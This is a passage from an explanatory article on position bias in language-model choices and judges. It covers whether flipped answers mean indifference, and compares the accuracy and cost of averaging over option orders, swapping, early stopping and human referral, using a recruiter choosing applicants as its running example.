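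| Sum offered | Preference for the money, in log-odds | Choice with money first | Choice with car first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −3 | Car | Car |
| $2,000 | −1 | Money | Car |
| $3,000 | 0 | Money | Car |
| $5,000 | 1 | Money | Car |
| $10,000 | 3 | Money | Money |

This reproduces GPT-4o's answers at all three sums that Mazeika and colleagues report, yet the model is indifferent only at $3,000. It prefers the car at $2,000 and the money at $5,000, but at both sums the effect of an option's position outweighs the preference, so counting choices across both orders gives a tie.

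A consistent model can't be strictly indifferent between the car and a whole range of sums. If it were indifferent between the car and either $2,000 or $5,000, it would also have to be indifferent between $2,000 and $5,000. So if GPT-4o answers A over a range of sums, it must have a weak preference at some of them that its answers don't show. Mazeika and colleagues partly allow for this when they describe the answer as showing the lack of a strong opinion.

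In a public online discussion, a reader suggested to Mazeika that "ten lives saved, listed as A" and "ten lives saved, listed as B" could be treated as separate outcomes, each with its own estimated utility, instead of averaging the orders. The difference between the two utilities would show how much the slot is worth, in the same units as money or lives. Since a model may favour A on some questions and B on others, the reader proposed comparing the favoured slot with the other one on each question. Mazeika answered with the indifference argument, adding that people who don't care might also always pick A. The reader found this sensible and was no longer sure the proposal was a good idea.

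Another participant argued that order effects are just one more source of variation, which the variances in the formula already cover. That is a fair defence of the fitted averages, but it doesn't explain why the choices vary.

The reader's proposal still seems worth trying because it could help separate the two explanations. If the slot adds a constant amount, choices should flip whenever the preference is smaller than that amount. If "always A" is a special response to equal options, the slot effect should be large when the options are equal and small otherwise.

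### Portfolios with a plain winner

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, provide some of the data needed. They had models choose between investment portfolios described only by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. Seven open models each saw three kinds of pair, with 180 pairs of each kind, in both orders:

| Kind of pair | Same slot chosen in both orders | Average strength of preference, in log-odds |
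|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% | 6.1 |
| The higher return comes with higher risk | 14.0% | 4.2 |
| Equal on the estimated utility scale | 42.0% | 1.8 |

The last column shows the size of the preference after averaging over the orders. The zero is out of 1,260 pairs, so order never made a model choose a plainly worse portfolio. Both explanations predict this, because a preference of 6.1 would outweigh any ordinary slot effect.

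The other two rows fit pure indifference less well. The models didn't treat even the "equal" pairs as equal. Their average preference of 1.8 means odds of about six to one. The slot also decided 14% of the choices between a safer portfolio and a more profitable one. Those choices affect what the investor ends up with, which counts against Buchanan and Foster's suggestion that slot bias has no economic cost because it appears only between identical portfolios.

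The test with two identical portfolios better supports the indifference argument. Qwen3-14B put an average of more than 99.9% of its probability on one label. That implies a slot effect of at least 7.6 in log-odds, compared with about 1.4 when the portfolios differed. For six of the seven open models, the effect was larger between identical portfolios than between different ones. A default answer for cases with nothing to choose between could explain this, but a constant slot bonus can't.

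However, behaviour with identical options may be a poor guide to behaviour on real questions here, as it was when Laya was given twelve identical options. A model can also express indifference without always choosing A. Llama-3.1-8B split its probability about 58 to 42 between identical portfolios, and almost exactly evenly after Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned it with a penalty for treating identical portfolios differently.

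### Preferences that temperature zero hides

*Fragile Preferences* offers a way to detect a preference behind a flip. At temperature zero a model gives its most probable answer, so a small lead and a large one look the same. At temperature one it draws answers in proportion to their probabilities, and repeated answers can reveal a small lead. The study sorts pairs into three categories:

- A preference is robust if the model picks the same candidate in both orders at temperature zero, and also picks it more than half the time at temperature one.
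- It is fragile if the slot decides the choice at temperature zero, but one candidate wins more than half the time at temperature one.
- The model is indifferent if the slot decides at temperature zero and each candidate wins half the time at temperature one.

An example in the study gives option a a utility of 5, option b a utility of 5.1, and whichever is listed first a bonus of 0.2. Without noise, the first option always wins, which hides the preference for b. If sampling at temperature 1 adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's utility, b wins 87.5% of the time when listed first and 37.5% when listed second. Averaged over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the time, which shows the preference for b.

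The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on résumés and on paint colours for a child's room. At temperature zero, an option's position decided all twelve colour comparisons. At temperature one, with 600 answers per comparison, eight of the twelve showed a statistically significant preference. Llama chose hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time, and Claude chose black over hot pink 61% of the time. Five of twelve résumé pairs also showed a preference, the strongest being 66% to 34%.

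In these cases, the slot made the model choose, in one of the two orders, the option it rated lower, so tie-breaking can't be the whole explanation. "Lower" here refers only to the model's own choices at temperature one, and nobody tested whether, for example, black is a better colour for a nursery. The researchers selected pairs on which the models had no consistent winner, so the rate of eight in twelve doesn't show how common fragile preferences are in ordinary use.

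The test can also miss a preference. Claude chose the second of two weak résumés essentially every time, even at temperature one. Across both orders, each résumé therefore won half the time, which is indifference under the study's definition, but a slot effect that strong could hide a real preference. If a provider returns probabilities, averaging the log-odds over both orders is a more sensitive test and needs only two requests.

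### First among the good, last among the bad

Mazeika and colleagues describe a default that mostly favours the same letter. In *Fragile Preferences*, the favoured slot depended on the quality of the candidates. These are the shares of résumé pairs in which each model chose the first, at temperature one:

| Quality of both résumés | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
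| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Colours produced a similar shift. Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model, chose the first colour 91% of the time among the most suitable colours and 2% among the least suitable.

The researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that a model compares each option with an implicit standard, which would help the first option if it is above the standard and hurt it if it is below. This does not easily explain why GPT-4o-mini, given lists of three résumés, favoured the middle one in three of the four quality groups. Llama showed no such preference, and with one set of colours it split its choices evenly between the first and last and never chose the middle one.

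If the favoured position changes with the applicants' quality, the model isn't following a fixed rule such as "if in doubt, answer A". It could still be breaking ties, for example by choosing the first applicant when all are good and the last when all are bad. The hidden preferences at temperature one are stronger evidence against tie-breaking.

### Does reasoning settle the choice?

If a model is really indifferent, letting it reason before answering shouldn't usually produce a firm choice. Won and colleagues tried this with their 18 dilemmas about values, counting those on which a model's usual letter stayed the same after the options were swapped. For Claude Opus 4.8, the count was 11 through Anthropic's command-line program, 7 through the ordinary API, and 4 with reasoning switched on. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning reduced the count from all 18 to 4.

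The models also became more decisive. On a scale where 0 means an even split on every dilemma and 1 means a unanimous choice, DeepSeek rose from 0.06 to 0.63. Its earlier 50–50 results therefore didn't show settled indifference. Won and colleagues don't treat the answers given with reasoning as the model's true values, which is reasonable because reasoning could also create a preference that wasn't there before. For Opus, most of the gain came from changing the access route, before reasoning was switched on.

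Asking for an explanation before the choice increased the slot effect in some of Buchanan and Foster's small models. In log-odds, it rose from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 and from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's choices became more decisive in general, which may account for part of its increase, but Gemma's response to differences in return barely changed. A recruiter can't assume that asking for reasons will remove the effect of order.

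### What it costs to count flips as ties

If a study scores every flip as a tie, it matters whether flips show indifference. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which qualities a future update should improve. The 32 qualities, such as honesty and pride, formed 496 pairs. Each model saw every pair in both orders under each of eight wordings, for 31,744 answers in all. A quality's score is the share of its 31 pairings that it wins, and a pairing counts as half a win when the two orders disagree.

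| Model | Decisive pairs whose winner flipped |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.8% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 46.2% |

Scoring flips as ties pulls scores towards 50%. Żatuchin found this effect in comparisons of human and machine writing, where counting the pairs decided by slot changed a result by 14.5 percentage points on average and by as much as 42.4. At the flip rates in Yazan's study, a quality that wins 80% of the pairs on which the two orders agree would score 74% with GPT-5.6-Terra and 66% with Claude-Sonnet-5.

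A score near 50% is especially hard to interpret. Honesty scored 50.0% with Qwen, which could mean 15 wins, 15 losses and a tie, or 31 ties. When Yazan changed the question so that improving one quality would reduce the other, honesty rose to 77.4%. Yazan concludes that Qwen refuses to trade honesty away. The new wording may instead have produced fewer flips, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

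A score of 50% is right for the ties if flips mean indifference, but if the slot is overriding weak preferences, the ties hide results that the models' probabilities might reveal. Yazan acknowledges that the rankings for Qwen and Claude are less precise than their scores suggest. The wider margins of error also make changes harder to detect, so the small number of significant shifts between wordings (26 of 384) is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it looks. Yazan switched reasoning off for every request. Repeating the test with reasoning would be worthwhile, because in Won and colleagues' study the same Claude model kept its letter when the order changed on 9 of 18 dilemmas through the command-line program and on 3 with reasoning.

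### Telling the explanations apart

The simplest test is to let the model say it has no preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o used a rating scale to compare the value of lives in different countries. It answered "No preference" for every pair of countries when the scale had a neutral midpoint, but its answers produced a ranking when the scale had none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models to state a preference and offered "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers, and the models chose one of these in 48.2% to 100% of cases.

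These results show that forced choices can make a model seem to have firm preferences, but a declared tie doesn't prove indifference. A model may declare a tie because it has learned not to rank human lives, whatever its probabilities would show. "Depends" may also mean that the question lacks a necessary detail. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates indifference from conflict, where different considerations favour different options. For example, a model might be undecided between an applicant with more experience and one with better references without rating them as equally good.

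The recruiter can learn more by combining several tests:

| What she finds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The averaged log-odds are close to zero, and a small improvement to either applicant makes that applicant win in both orders | Indifference |
| The averaged log-odds are close to zero, but small improvements settle nothing | Conflict, or a slot effect strong enough to hide the improvement |
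| The averaged log-odds clearly favour one applicant, but the slot effect is larger | A weak preference that the slot overrides |
| An outside standard shows that one applicant is better, and the model picks the other in one of the orders | An error |

An error can occur together with any of the other three. A model that can't tell a good nurse from a bad one may be indifferent between them, but the recruiter would still be wrong to choose at random. Identifying an error requires a standard that doesn't come from the model. If an exam question has one right answer and the model's choice flips, at least one of its two answers was wrong. For job applicants, the recruiter can include a few pairs in which one applicant is clearly better. Nurse A in the opening example had a year more of both kinds of experience than nurse C, so if the model picks C over A in any order, it has made a mistake.

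## Does balancing the order make verdicts more accurate, and at what cost?

Balancing the order makes a comparison fair between slots, but the model can still pick the wrong nurse. For example, a model that chose the longest CV whatever the order would pass any test for slot bias.

Scoring each option alone is perfectly fair in this sense. Hanna and Feng, in *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), tried it on multiple-choice questions by asking a model to score every option from 0 to 100 and taking the highest. They also had a model answer in its own words before it saw the options, then had a language model match that answer to an option. Neither method reliably improved accuracy, while rotating the options often did, according to the summary by Khan, L and Misri in *Bits or permutations?* (2026).

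Averaging over orders can make a model consistently wrong. Suppose X is the right answer, and over the three rotations the model picks Y, Y and X. A majority vote returns Y whichever rotation comes first, so the answer no longer flips, but it is now always wrong instead of being right a third of the time. Ok and colleagues found that combining each order with its reverse lowered the flip rate partly by settling questions on the same wrong option.

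The flip rate also limits how much averaging can help. If an option has the highest probability in every rotation, it also has the highest average, so averaging only changes the answers to questions that flip. If 6% of questions flip across the rotations, averaging can't raise or lower accuracy by more than 6 percentage points compared with any single rotation. The recruiter can therefore estimate the most she could gain by measuring the flip rate on a sample, without knowing any right answers.

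Balancing the order may improve accuracy very little on short lists. AnyJev's rotations added six or seven points on lists of twenty, but when Zhang and colleagues ran two models on 46,320 decisions with ten options or fewer, the rotations added only 0.2 and 0.6 points.

### Ten orders against ten repeats

An average over ten orders should do better than one request simply because it uses ten requests. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, allowed for this by giving three methods the same budget. (This is not the Xu who estimated Claude Sonnet 4.6's slot bonus.) A judge read one text and chose the best-fitting description from a list of five, worth 1 to 5 points. It did this ten times per text:

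- in balanced orders, which were the five rotations of 1 to 5 and the five rotations of 5 to 1;
- in ten random orders;
- or in the usual order, 1 to 5, every time.

The candidates here are the five score descriptions, and some judges chose certain positions much more often than others. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last description 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, although each score appeared equally often in both positions. GPT-OSS-20B tended to choose the first description, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no position bias.

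Xu and colleagues averaged the ten scores for each text and measured their correlation with human ratings. Six judges and two sets of texts made 12 comparisons. Balanced and random orders were statistically indistinguishable in 10 of them, and the correlations never differed by more than 0.015. Balanced orders beat the fixed order in 8 of the 12 and never clearly lost. Here are the changes in correlation for four of the judges:

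| Judge | Stories, balanced minus fixed | Summaries, balanced minus fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.075 | +0.083 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.021 (could be chance) | +0.018 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.009 (could be chance) | +0.050 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.076 | +0.011 (could be chance) |

The researchers conclude that reordering improves agreement with people mainly when the judge is already strongly biased. That conclusion fits GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS model well.

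The comparison with the fixed order may somewhat overstate the benefit of reordering. If the repeats ran at temperature zero, the study's default, a judge would have given nearly the same score all ten times, so the average would stay close to a whole number. Averaging over ten different orders can produce a fractional score such as 3.4, and finer scores can correlate better with human ratings even if no slot has an advantage.

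Random orders probably did as well as balanced ones because any imbalance evens out over 576 story ratings or 1,600 summary ratings. A recruiter with one list of applicants should still balance the slots exactly.

Fewer than ten orders may be enough, though. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%. A small change in correlation can also hide changes that matter, since the order of the descriptions changed which answer came top on 15% to 41% of prompts.

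### When swapping lowers the score

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found much less slot bias. Five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw 50 pairs of identical answers and could declare a tie. For each judge, the shares of pairs on which it chose the first and second answers differed by at most 0.04. When the answers had the same content but different formatting, the judges chose the formatted answer more often, by 0.10 for GPT-4o and by 0.40 to 0.76 for the other four.

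Swapping the order of the answers can't remove a preference for formatting or wordiness. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. A recruiter who corrects only for order may miss a larger bias from layout.

Soumik's conclusion that slot bias is now negligible goes too far. A judge can see that two identical texts match and call a tie, which is weak evidence of how it would judge two different answers of similar quality. The measure would also miss a judge that favours the first slot on some pairs and the second on others, because those biases cancel out. On the slightly different stories in Mazur's benchmark, the median model reversed 45% of its decisions.

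Soumik also tested swapping as a remedy, where the judge sees both orders and the method returns a tie if the two verdicts disagree. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human verdicts by 4.7 points. With a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning added, the gain was 7.5 points for Gemini and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning alone accounted for 7.3 of Claude's points, so swapping explains only part of that gain.

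Swapping lowered the accuracy of three judges on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. The scoring probably explains this. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie counts as a mistake, and swapping gets a pair right only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. Apart from random variation between runs, it can't be more accurate than either order alone. MT-Bench's human verdicts include ties, so a tie can be correct there.

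Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 70 pairs out of 100, right in one order on 20, and wrong in both on 10:

| Method | Right | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order, chosen at random | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Both orders, with a tie if they disagree | 70 | 20 | 10 |

Swapping the order halves the number of wrong winners but lowers accuracy by ten points. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a tie matters, and it may matter very little to a recruiter who can interview both applicants.

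### Which models gain?

*Bits or permutations?* tested two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 1,200 four-option questions. The team, which included Khan and Logesh L from the Laya experiments, rounded the models' weights to fewer bits, which saves memory but damages the model. They also averaged the probabilities over the four rotations of the options.

| Model and precision | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, four rotations |
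|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, 16 bits | 49.4% | 54.8% |
| 0.6B, 4 bits | 35.1% | 47.8% |
| 0.6B, 3 bits | 25.4% | 26.0% |
| 1.7B, 16 bits | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| 1.7B, 4 bits | 61.8% | 66.8% |
| 1.7B, 3 bits | 26.6% | 28.0% |

At 4 bits the smaller model answered A 78% of the time, but its outputs still held some information about which answers were correct, and averaging recovered it. At 3 bits both models were close to guessing, so averaging had almost nothing to recover. Averaging therefore helps most when a model has a strong slot preference but can still partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

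Accuracy doesn't capture all of the instability, because it stays the same when a model switches from one wrong option to another. Such switches made up 34% of the smaller 16-bit model's answer changes between two orders and 25% of the larger model's. Averaging over rotations didn't remove all the flips. Khan and colleagues averaged over the four rotations of the original list and, separately, over the four rotations of the reversed list. The two averages gave different answers on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger.

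Stronger models can become more accurate too. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* describes a method that gives a judge the same candidates in seven orders and picks the most factual candidate. Accuracy rose from 86.0% to 91.3% with GPT-5.4 and from 86.3% to 89.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method also pools scores, ranks and signs of uncertainty from the seven runs, so reordering may not explain the whole gain.

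Results from smaller tests are less certain. In *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering from research papers, a vote over three orders raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. But the test had only 50 questions, and the vote changed just four answers, all from wrong to right, which gives a p-value of 0.125 on an exact test.

Position bias may not be detectable when a model scores very high on a test. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested four commercial models on five exam subjects, using every order of the answer options, for a total of 24,000 requests. Position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Tamba argues that the absence of a signal above that range means that bias could not be measured, not that the models were unbiased.

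If a model's answer flips when the options are rotated, at least one of its answers must be wrong. Ok and colleagues show that with four options, the flip rate therefore can't exceed four times the error rate. A model that is right 99% of the time can flip on at most 4% of questions. The same model might flip far more often on harder questions.

The lower limit looks less general. Khan and colleagues easily detected bias in the 16-bit Qwen3-0.6B, which was right only 49% of the time and put 40% of its answers in the last slot. Tamba's 24,000 requests come to about 50 questions per model and subject if each order ran once, so a larger sample might have revealed more bias in weak models too. Either way, a recruiter should test her judge on applicants who are hard to tell apart, because a judge that shows no bias on easy pairs may still show it on close ones.

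### What the extra orders cost

The number of requests depends on which orders the recruiter runs:

| Candidates | One order | All rotations | All permutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Running every permutation is realistic for up to four or five candidates. Rotations remain practical for longer lists, although each prompt grows with the list. The requests are independent, so sending them all at once takes little longer than sending one.

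Some corrections need fewer requests, but they have the weaknesses described earlier. CapCal needs one extra blank prompt, and Runoff shortens the list before rotating it. Liu and colleagues also tested a correction that, like PriDe, rotates the options in only 5% of the questions. With twenty options, this averages 1.95 requests per question.

Someone who runs a model on their own computer can use extra computation either to run the comparison in a second order or to store the model's weights more precisely. Khan and colleagues compared these options by how much weight data the computer has to read. Running two orders at 6 bits read 0.78 times as much data as one order at 16 bits, and was more accurate by 4.1 points for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger. Two orders at 4 bits read about as much data as one order at 8 bits, but were less accurate by 8.3 and 2.1 points. Rounding to 6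 bits did no measurable harm in these two models, so it was worth rounding that far to make room for a second order, but not further.

These figures come from simulated rounding with a very simple method, and the exact break-even point will differ for other models. The count also assumes that the computer reads the weights again for each order. If it processes all the orders together, it reads the weights only once, and the extra orders take much less work.

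### Stopping once the leader is clear

Many questions don't need every rotation. If one applicant leads by a wide margin after four orders, the remaining sixteen will probably not change the result. Zhang and colleagues built a stopping rule for AnyJev on this idea:

1. Start with rotations that are far apart. With twenty options, these move the list by 0, 10, 5 and 15 places.
2. After each rotation, average the logarithms of each option's probabilities so far.
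3. Subtract the second-highest average from the highest to get the margin.
4. Stop once there are at least two rotations and the margin reaches a set threshold.

The margin is a difference in log-odds because a difference in probability stops being informative near 1. With two options, a log-odds margin of 5 corresponds to a probability gap of 0.987, and doubling the margin to 10 raises the gap only to 0.9999.

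Choosing the threshold requires a batch of past questions but not their correct answers. Zhang and colleagues ran every rotation on every question in the batch. They used a third of the questions to find a threshold at which early stopping almost always gave the same answer as the full set of rotations. They then counted the disagreements in the other two-thirds and calculated a 95% upper confidence limit on the true disagreement rate. The check needs separate questions because a threshold will look better than it is on the questions used to choose it.

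The target was a disagreement rate below 1%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rule met it on both tasks with a verified limit of 0.79%, using 10.6 of 18 rotations on the first task and 9.0 of 20 on the second. The threshold on the first task was 10.25, or odds of about 28,000 to one. Qwen3-8B narrowly missed the target on one task, with a limit of 1.05%, and no threshold worked on the other. In those cases the safe choice is to run every rotation.

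The limit concerns agreement with the full rotation average, which can itself be wrong. Setting up the rule also takes many prompts. One disagreement in 600 questions gives a limit of 0.79%, so the whole batch must have held about 900 questions, or 16,200 prompts with 18 options. The rule saves 7.4 rotations per decision, so it takes about 2,200 decisions to make up for those prompts. It therefore suits a company that routes customer queries all day better than a recruiter filling one post.

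### Asking again when the votes are level

In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking* (2025), Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues at Spotify designed a method for judges that return only a choice. They asked a model to compare two candidates once in each order and stopped if one candidate had more votes. If the votes were tied, they asked again in both orders and recounted, up to a limit of 24 requests.

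The method relies on a regularity that Vardasbi and colleagues found in three language models and five datasets. For all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, the model gave the same answer all 12 times in at least one of the two orders. They suggest that the model's preference and its slot bias favour the same candidate in the order that gives consistent answers, but conflict in the other order.

Suppose a model always picks X when X comes first, and when Y comes first it picks Y 80% of the time and X 20%. The votes are level after each pair of requests until the model picks X with Y first. Y can't catch up after that, because every later pair gives X at least one vote. With the limit of 24 requests, the comparison takes about nine on average and ends level about 7% of the time.

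Most pairs settled much sooner. The average was between 3.1 and 9.4 requests, depending on the model and task. This saved 81% of the requests needed to always make 24, with the same accuracy. A second version also asked the judge how confident it was and used the answers to predict how long a tie would last. It stopped earlier on pairs that seemed unlikely to be resolved, saving 87% of the requests with slightly lower accuracy. Running each order only once was clearly less accurate than either version. Every test pair had a better candidate, so any remaining tie counted against accuracy, as on LLMBar.

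Repeating requests helps only if the model's answers vary. If a single-pass decision model returns the same probabilities each time, repetition will never break a tie. The recruiter can instead average the log-odds over the two orders.

### More orders, a tie or a person

For a ranking built from many comparisons, one randomly chosen order per pair is often enough. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated seven political science studies with language models. Swapping the order changed Jev's choice on 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, but the overall scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982. With results like these, the recruiter would probably learn more by comparing new pairs than by repeating the old ones in reverse.

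A single decision about two real people should use both orders every time, because there are no other comparisons for the errors to average out over. For a longer list, it should use all the rotations or a Williams square. More orders are worth running when the flip rate on similar cases is high and the averaged lead is still small, but not if the model is close to guessing on questions with known answers.

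Split votes alone are a poor reason to declare a tie, since they may hide a real preference. If the averaged log-odds are close to zero, or the votes remain level after many requests, a tie is a fair result, provided she can interview both. If she must pick one winner, she needs a tie-break that doesn't depend on order. A good tie-break can also reduce the number of requests needed. In *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026), where a model chose among eight database queries, four orders with a tie-break gave about as consistent a choice as eight orders without one.

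When a mistake would be serious, disagreement between orders is a useful reason to refer the case to a person. Khan and colleagues measured how well the share of rotations that agreed with the averaged answer separated right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, this share scored 0.70 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.80 for the larger. That is about as good as the averaged probability, and the share can be calculated even when a judge returns only letters.

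In the example of 100 pairs, referring the 20 disagreements would leave the recruiter with 80 automatic verdicts, of which 10 are wrong. Those 10 are as unanimous as the 70 correct ones, and further reordering will expose a wrong verdict only if a new order happens to change the judge's answer. She should also have somebody check a random sample of the 80.
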